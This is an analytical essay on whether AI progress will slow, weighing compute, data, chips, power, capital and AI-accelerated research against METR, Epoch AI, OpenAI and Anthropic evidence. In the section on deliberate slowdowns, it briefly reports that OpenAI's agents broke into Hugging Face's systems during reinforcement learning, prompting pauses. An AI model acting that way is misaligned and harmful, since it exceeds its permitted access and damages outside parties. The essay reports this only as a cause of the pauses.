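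Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the missing growth. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training could grow that fast only because it had started so small. Epoch AI estimated that this stage took about 6 × 10^23 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, while the largest training runs of the time took more than 10^26.

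If P is the compute for pretraining and R the compute for reinforcement learning, then a tenfold increase in R multiplies the total by

(P + 10R) / (P + R)

| R as a share of P beforehand | Increase in total training compute |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 9.2-fold |

With total compute growing 4-fold a year, a developer has enough for the increase in the top row after about three weeks. If reasoning training and pretraining start with equal shares, this takes about 15 months, even if pretraining gets no more compute. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year if the tenfold jumps continued, and warned that reasoning models might improve more slowly from then on.

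#### Ord's version

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates how little each increase in compute improves performance, using the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer questions, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase.

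Ord then compares this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. From his slopes and two published estimates of how training trades off against thinking time, he concludes that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to give the same boost. He estimates that by October 2025 developers had already made one such increase while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another would multiply the total cost by a million, which he considers impossible in the foreseeable future. He expects perhaps one more tenfold increase at a reasonable price.

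That would leave longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into better results. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for thinking time whenever someone uses the model.

Ord also gives dates in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), where he expects "a bit of slowdown" that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thinks reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matches pretraining, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already paid for a pretraining run of that size with GPT-4.5.

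#### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but disputes Ord's two conclusions about cost. The price of a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds.

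Epoch AI also considers Ord's slopes unreliable. The charts contain few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. In one published set of experiments, which used much less compute, changing the training algorithm more than doubled the slope. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was only a small part of the cost.

The point about slopes is strong, because Ord's millionfold figure multiplies several rough ratios. The point about prices is a weaker reply to a forecast of slower progress, because making last year's capability cheaper doesn't extend this year's frontier. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks may overstate how fast prices are falling for real work.

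A more direct test is whether longer horizons have cost more relative to human labour. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises the possibility that part of METR's trend comes from spending more on each hour of work. But an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of the AI relative to a human, measured at each model's 50% horizon, hadn't risen from one model to the next. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost. If that holds up, a limit on how much customers will pay for thinking time can't explain an imminent slowdown in METR's trend. The analysis doesn't cover training costs, so the arithmetic in the table still applies.

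#### What has happened since

Progress through September 2026 showed no clear sign of the catch-up. METR's readings for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the first half of 2026 were still above the seven-month trend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. That rise is in line with the trend since 2024.

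This counts against a sharp slowdown in early 2026 but hardly against Ord's forecast, since he expected little slowing before 2027. Developers may also have found another source of growth. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. He points out that if Anthropic made an unusually large increase in training compute, it can't keep scaling up at that rate.

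The argument identifies a plausible cause, and its arithmetic is sound, but it lacks a measurement of R/P because leading developers don't publish how they divide their training compute. In October 2025 Ord thought they were probably close to equal shares, but he later thought they still had a tenfold increase to go. That increase would take only four months at the pace from o1 to o3, but about 20 months at 4-fold growth a year. The argument supports at most a likely return towards the seven-month trend at some point from 2026 to 2028.

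### The length of a training run

Developers can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can overtake a very long run by using better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a developer wants a model ready on a fixed date and begins training L years earlier. Training longer adds compute in proportion to L, but fixes the chips and algorithms at an earlier date. If these improve at a combined logarithmic rate of q per year, the value of the run is proportional to

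L × exp(-qL)

which is greatest when L = 1/q. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips offering 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year, q is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or about 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On the current trend, training runs reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This is the best-defined date for any of the inputs, but reaching that length would slow growth only modestly. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, it would still grow 3.6-fold without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs. In the growth account with 3-fold efficiency gains, g falls by 12%, and a four-month doubling time becomes four and a half months. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of past compute growth to longer runs, about a third. With that share, g falls by 20% and the doubling time becomes five months.

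Developers could avoid even this slowdown by using more chips at once, in larger data centres or across several of them, if enough chips are available.

### Text to train on

The supply of human writing grows far more slowly than training datasets do. *AI in 2030* reports that these datasets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year and forecasts that high-quality human text will become scarce.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that the shortage of training text will come sooner than the Chinchilla results suggest. Those results put the best ratio at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Many newer models are sparse, meaning that they use only a small part of the network for each token, and the essay suggests that 240 tokens per parameter might be best for these. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations for N active parameters and D tokens. A run of 4 × 10^27 operations, which is possible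 in 2026 according to the essay, would then need about 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter.

Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before duplicates and junk were filtered out. Developers can train a model on the same text up to about five times with little loss, so the archive supplies at most 1,200 trillion tokens of training. If developers keep the ratio of text to parameters fixed, the text they need grows with the square root of compute, or 2.2-fold a year if compute grows 5-fold. Demand would then pass 1,200 trillion tokens within a year and a half if it starts at 400 trillion in 2026, or in almost three years if it starts at 115 trillion. But if three quarters of the archive is unusable, the limit drops to 300 trillion, and a developer who needs 400 trillion has already run out.

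Even a precise date for running out of human text wouldn't be enough to date a general slowdown, since there are substitutes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text as it attempts problems. *AI in 2030* expects such synthetic data, along with images and video, to be sufficient until 2030. A shortage of human text is a better reason to expect slower gains from pretraining. Reinforcement learning also depends on a supply of suitable problems, which *How far can reasoning models scale?* warns isn't unlimited. Nobody seems to have measured that supply.

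### Chips

The limit on computing power is easier to measure, because the leading developers can't use more chips than the world has. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the share of global AI compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 at 20% to 30%. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

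If the three companies' combined computing power keeps growing 4-fold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, the rate at which additions to it have recently grown, their share of the stock grows 1.6-fold a year. They would then need every AI chip in the world by 2028 or early 2029. If the stock keeps tripling each year, they would need every chip by around 2030 or 2031. Google, Meta and Chinese companies will keep some of their chips, so the three companies would reach the limit somewhat earlier.

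From then on, the three could grow only about as fast as the total. A fall from 4-fold to 2.5-fold growth would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about five months if algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, and to about six if algorithms slow down in proportion to compute. This is a good candidate for a dated slowdown because the limit is measured and the date is roughly known, but the predicted slowdown is mild.

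Developers could keep increasing the compute used in a single training run for some time after growth in their total compute slows, by taking chips away from experiments or from serving customers. *AI in 2030* estimated in 2025 that the largest run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity, so developers could increase its share fortyfold before it used all of that capacity.

Customers are competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can generate grows 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand grows about 10-fold. Todd notes that the rental price of computing power, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months of early 2026. Rising prices are evidence that there is already a shortage. They make it more expensive to reserve chips for research, but they also increase the reward for building more chips.

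Efficiency gains relieve part of the shortage. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Supply can also jump between quarters. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The apparent slowing in global additions of computing capacity since 2024 isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI thinks it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

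#### Lead times

Large projects take longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long developers must wait for each kind of expansion:

| Expansion | Investment | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
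| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay argues that investors will pay for one expansion at a time, waiting to see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, rather than commit a thousand times today's spending at once. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, and the delays accumulate. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. The longer waits move that date to about 2035.

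The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The essay says it may be only half as large, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days when one to two years was typical. So far, spending hasn't slowed as the essay expected. The essay put growth in OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put growth in the company's compute spending at 3-fold.

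Lead times help date a slowdown because they make future chip supply partly visible. For production in 2029, construction of a new advanced factory has to be under way by about 2025, while an upgrade to an existing factory can wait until 2027. Forecasters can therefore check a predicted shortage in a particular year against construction and equipment orders several years ahead.

### Electric power

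Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) lists power as one of four possible constraints on training, along with chips, data and delays within the computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. Record power for a single data centre has since grown slightly faster, doubling every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

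Computing power grows faster than power consumption because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Together, the records for computing capacity and power consumption imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites improves by about 40% a year.

Total electricity supply doesn't justify an early date for a slowdown. *AI in 2030* projects that AI data centres will use between about 1% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030. Getting gigawatts to one place is harder, and a large power plant takes two to three years to build even on Epoch AI's optimistic estimate. But developers can spread the load across many sites. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving customers each used roughly a third of AI's power, and serving customers is easy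 to divide among sites. A local power shortage can delay a particular data centre, but to justify a date for AI as a whole, a forecaster would have to show that developers couldn't find enough power at the other sites combined.

### Capital

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and reported that even this wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. *The Epoch Brief* projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. It had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and actual spending was $156.1 billion.

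The leading developers' own spending is growing faster than this, so it will reach a limit sooner. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, equivalent to about $40 billion a year, and estimates that it is quadrupling every year. Two more years at that rate would take it to $640 billion a year, close to what all the large cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. A third year would take it to about $2.6 trillion. It is hard to see how spending could keep quadrupling beyond 2028 or 2029 unless AI was already earning trillions of dollars.

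Revenue has kept up so far. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. They add that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. That is a reason to expect slower growth eventually, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both already grown faster than that.

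Developers can also spend money before they earn it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic is paying for its expansion and concluded that a lack of financing probably won't be the first thing to stop compute from growing.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to predict when a slowdown would occur, but a spending plan isn't a limit on inputs. Companies raise their plans when revenue is high and cut them when investors lose confidence. The projections also date from September 2025, before most of the revenue growth that You and Bye describe.

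*AI in 2030* judges that all these inputs could keep growing on trend until 2030. By then the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. The report claims that this growth is feasible, not that investors will pay for it. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break from the trend before 2030, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. A loss of investor confidence could slow AI sooner than any physical limit, and measuring the supply of inputs would not show when.

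### Slowdowns by decision

Developers and governments can also slow AI down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models, until it had better safeguards. Between the two announcements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to coordinate the speed of progress.

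A curve fitted to capability data up to June 2026 couldn't have predicted any of these dates. An analysis of chip and power supplies couldn't have either, because OpenAI stopped training while it still had both.

Unlike a shortage, a pause only delays progress if growth then resumes at its old rate. A two-week pause would make every later milestone two weeks late. With four-month doublings, the horizon at any later date would be about 8% shorter than without the pause, a difference far too small for METR to detect. A six-month pause would reduce the horizon to about a third of what it would have been, but the doubling time afterwards would still be four months. Neither pause is therefore a slowdown in the sense used here. A lasting rule that held the growth of training compute to 2-fold a year would cause a slowdown, and the growth account can be used to estimate its approximate size.

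Public measurements can also mislead when developers hold models back. If a company keeps training but delays a release, the curve of public models flattens while the capabilities of its unreleased models keep rising. The public curve also keeps rising for a while after a company pauses training if it releases models it has already finished.

Forecasting decisions to pause means judging how likely serious incidents are, how companies will respond, and whether governments will turn voluntary promises into rules. A pause may become more likely as AI becomes more capable, since the break-in that led to OpenAI's first pause required agents able to carry it out. If so, faster progress would make a deliberate slowdown more likely, even with plentiful chips, power and money.

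## Do current measurements show a slowdown?

Any slowdown will first look like a small shortfall from the old trend. Suppose growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fell from 15 points a year to 10. At 5 ECI points per doubling, METR's time horizon would then double every six months instead of every four. That would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AI, but after six months the best ECI score would be only 2.5 points below the old trend.

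Irregular releases alone can produce a gap of that size. The best score rises only when a developer releases a better model, so after three months without a new record it is almost 4 points below a trend of 15 points a year. The next strong release may close the gap at once.

The table estimates how long it would take to notice the change. It assumes that a record-setting model appears every three months and that a typical one scores 2 points above or below the trend, through measurement error or real differences between releases. The last column gives the chance that a standard test at the 95% level would detect the slowdown:

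| Time since the slowdown | Shortfall | Record models so far | Standard error of the new growth rate | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2.5 points | 3 | 5.7 points a year | 14% |
| 12 months | 5 points | 5 | 2.5 points a year | 51% |
| 18 months | 7.5 points | 7 | 1.5 points a year | 91% |
| 24 months | 10 points | 9 | 1.0 points a year | over 99% |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the old rate of 15 points as known exactly. If the typical scatter is 4 points instead of 2, the chance of detection after 18 months falls to 38%.

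Time horizons are even noisier. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, which is a factor of 3.6 on either side of the geometric midpoint. The same slowdown would leave the horizon at half the old trend's value after one year and a quarter after two. With an interval that wide, a single model's measurement would not clearly show the slowdown for almost two years.

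Claims of a speed-up face the same difficulty. In spring 2026, Todd used the link between METR's results and Anthropic's version of the ECI to project that Claude Mythos Preview would have a horizon of around 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. The 80% figure would have meant six months of progress in two months. He still thought it was too early to tell whether a lasting acceleration had begun.

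### The index through autumn 2026

The best ECI score rose by about 12 points a year between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), 14 points a year between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), and 15 points a year between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026. If anything, the pace increased, but the differences are far too small to establish that.

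The scores don't rule out a moderate slowdown. If each score is uncertain by 2 points, the rate of improvement between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra could be anywhere from 8 to 22 points a year. Given these scores, a stop is very unlikely and a return to the pace before 2024 is fairly unlikely, but the rate could still have fallen to 10 points a year in early 2026.

On OpenAI's own version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is further evidence against a slowdown during that period, although OpenAI chose the measure and the two versions may not use the same scale.

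### METR's study of Anthropic

Public scores cover only released models, but Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length on his blog, thezvi.

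Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

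METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, according to the German text of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. They estimate that AI itself accounts for around 80% of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but they consider this figure very uncertain and think other causes played a large part in late 2025.

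METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down and saw no significant ones for the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. This is useful evidence against a sharp slowdown at Anthropic before late 2027, but we can infer little from it about a chip shortage in 2028 or later. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks also changed several times during the study.

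#### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argues, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so add to the danger. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

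Naam calls the cuts irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. His complaint is about disclosure and doesn't show that METR's estimate is wrong. But the cuts prevent outsiders from testing the 80% figure, the number that matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will last. If a single improvement in training caused most of the acceleration, the pace could soon fall back, whereas AI assistance should become more useful as the models improve.

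The evidence that METR could publish is consistent with a smaller effect. Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

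If Anthropic had previously gained 15 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, 1.9 times that rate would be about 28 points a year. The best public score rose by only about 16 points in the thirteen months to September 2026. The difference might arise because Anthropic's unreleased models are far ahead of the public ones, or because its index gives more weight to the kinds of task on which its models improved most. Anthropic might also have been moving more slowly than the frontier as a whole and then sped up. Going from 8 points a year to 15 would nearly double its pace even if the frontier kept advancing at the same rate.

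#### A faster trend or a single jump?

One year of data also makes it hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Suppose scores rise at the old rate all year, except for a sudden gain at midyear worth about seven months of normal progress. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would be 1.9 times as steep as the old trend, even though growth is no faster after the jump than before it. When reasoning models arrived, Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper trend after it.

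Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump at Mythos as the explanation for the rise, though he says the public models alone could be explained that way. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9. That is better evidence of a faster trend than the public models alone provide. But three models trained within a few months of each other at one company may share the same advance, so they can't show how long the trend will last.

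Staff opinion is weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and individual productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

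### Real research work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives more detailed data about what AI agents accomplish in the company's own research. Their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. He compares the data with a projection that converts ECI scores into time horizons. For 1 September 2026, the projection gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

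The size of the gap depends on the comparison. When Naam matches the projection to the models behind the companies' data, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7 hours is also a projection. METR's measured 80% horizon had passed three hours in the spring, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Even this smaller gap is a serious objection to reading METR's hours as the length of real projects that an agent can finish unaided.

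#### A lower level or a slower rate

A gap between the real and projected horizons doesn't imply a slowdown. If agents could always handle real tasks only 1/133 as long as the projection suggests, both horizons would still double at the same rate. Real work would trail by about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling. If the ratio were 1/33, it would trail by 20 months. A critic whose only evidence is this gap should therefore expect the same milestones about two years later.

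Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. This finding does concern the rate of growth, and it would be stronger evidence of a slowdown if the slow growth continued over a longer period.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length of the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, which are the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. METR's formula then gives these horizons:

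| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam can therefore still be right that reliability grew slowly, even though success on long tasks at least doubled.

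The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been longer, at 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of a few minutes would be much better evidence.

#### Why reliability might stay low

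The success curve in OpenAI's data flattened between March and October, meaning that task length made less difference to whether an agent succeeded. The kind of work made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that regularly fails at one kind of work can't reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are.

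Some tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to ability, such as missing permissions or unclear instructions. Naam replies to this objection in an addendum. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, agents would need to succeed at 94% of the rest. On October's flat curve, tasks would have to be about six doublings shorter than the length at which agents complete half of the feasible ones. Without the impossible tasks, three doublings would be enough, so the measured 80% horizon would be too short by a factor of eight.

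These assignments would not by themselves explain a growing gap if their share stayed constant, but the mix can change. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that this may account for part of the measured gain.

A change in the mix of assignments could also hide a gain. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy assignments and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, while researchers become more ambitious and raise the share of hard assignments from 30% to 60%. Overall success rises only from 45% to 50%, although agents improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem.

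OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that real work is harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length. But showing a slowdown would require evidence of faster growth earlier, and the published figures start only in March.

### Can AI-run research postpone a slowdown?

A slowdown could come later than the limits on inputs suggest if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Accounts of how far this has gone differ between companies. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts of it are becoming automated. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch AI's trend.

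In October, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But such counts measure activity, and as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out, more activity doesn't establish that science is progressing faster. Agents may spend much of their time on experiments that nobody would have considered worth running before.

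#### From faster work to faster progress

The work that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up a researcher. If AI does a share p of the work in no time at all, the researcher finishes

1 / (1 - p)

times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, and automating 80% makes it five times as fast. To become 12 times as productive in this sense, a researcher would have to hand over about 92% of the work. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's success rates, although Anthropic's models and tasks may be different. OpenAI expects the tasks that resist automation to take up a growing share of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

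The amount of code is another rough indicator. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

Even doubling each researcher's output would raise the company's rate of progress by much less than a factor of two. In the growth account used for limits on inputs, compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and AI assistance directly speeds up only algorithmic efficiency. If research staff have two thirds of the weight in producing better algorithms, doubling their output makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and effective compute grow about 1.2 times as fast. For effective compute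 to grow 1.7 times as fast, researchers would need to become about 4.5 times as productive. METR's estimate therefore implies either that AI has a very large effect on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers or that the company's progress depends more on algorithms than it does in this account.

If the effect is that large and lasts, it could offset a substantial shortage of compute. In the same account, algorithms would have to improve 2.7 times as fast for a 1.7-fold overall acceleration, but only 1.8 times as fast to make up for a fall in compute growth from 5-fold to 2-fold a year. However, slower compute growth would also mean fewer experiments than planned, which would reduce the gain.

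#### The feedback condition

A one-time gain in research speed is different from a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR about a new economic model of this loop, which asks whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns can show what the condition means:

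dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × R^λ

Here R is research effort of every kind, not just compute for experiments. As before, λ is the response to effort and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let the same chips do more or better research. Writing this as R ∝ A^φ gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφ - β)

When λφ is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. When they are equal, growth stays exponential. When λφ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

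For example, suppose each doubling of efficiency requires 1.5 times as much research output as the last, and that the first doubling takes eight months:

| Increase in research output with each doubling of efficiency | Length of successive doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 1.25-fold | 8, 9.6, 11.5 and 13.8 months |
| 1.5-fold | 8, 8, 8 and 8 months |
| 1.875-fold | 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 months |

If the pattern in the last row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. Some other limit would have to slow the doublings before then, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or the maximum efficiency an algorithm can reach. The loop can therefore delay a slowdown but not prevent one.

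AI can also postpone a slowdown when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If better tools double research output once in the first row of the table, in addition to the 1.25-fold increases, the next four doublings of efficiency take 4, 4.8, 5.8 and 6.9 months, and the fifth takes 8.3. After about 21 months the pace is back where it started, but efficiency has grown 16-fold instead of about 5-fold.

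METR's result is compatible with any row of the table. It indicates that the pace at Anthropic went up and AI probably contributed, but a single year can't show whether the increase will lead to further increases. METR would need to measure the pace repeatedly while accounting for changes in compute and staff. The feedback is strong if the pace keeps rising without extra inputs, but at best just strong enough to hold the pace if it settles at twice its old level or starts to fall.

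#### The AI Futures forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, and puts AI's contribution five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

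They used several methods to date the first of these milestones:

| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
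| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could shift all of their dates. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overestimate their own productivity. They also found that the full model gives a later date if they assume AI had already produced a 1.2-fold speed-up by May, because the increase since then would have been slower.

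The full model is sensitive to whether METR is right. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. A result that surprising may mean that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose, to use illustrative figures, that METR would report a doubled pace in 60% of cases if AI's contribution really were that large, and in 10% if it were smaller. The report would then raise the probability of such a speed-up from 4% to 20%, and stronger evidence would raise it further. Keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up amounts to raising the probability to 100%.

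Public data may soon provide a partial test. If the pace of the whole frontier doubled, the ECI would rise by about 30 points a year instead of 15. That change is three times as large as the slowdown in the first table, so three record-setting models over six months would be enough to detect it about 75% of the time. The test would be less informative if Anthropic didn't release its best models, or if it had sped up only enough to match its competitors' pace.
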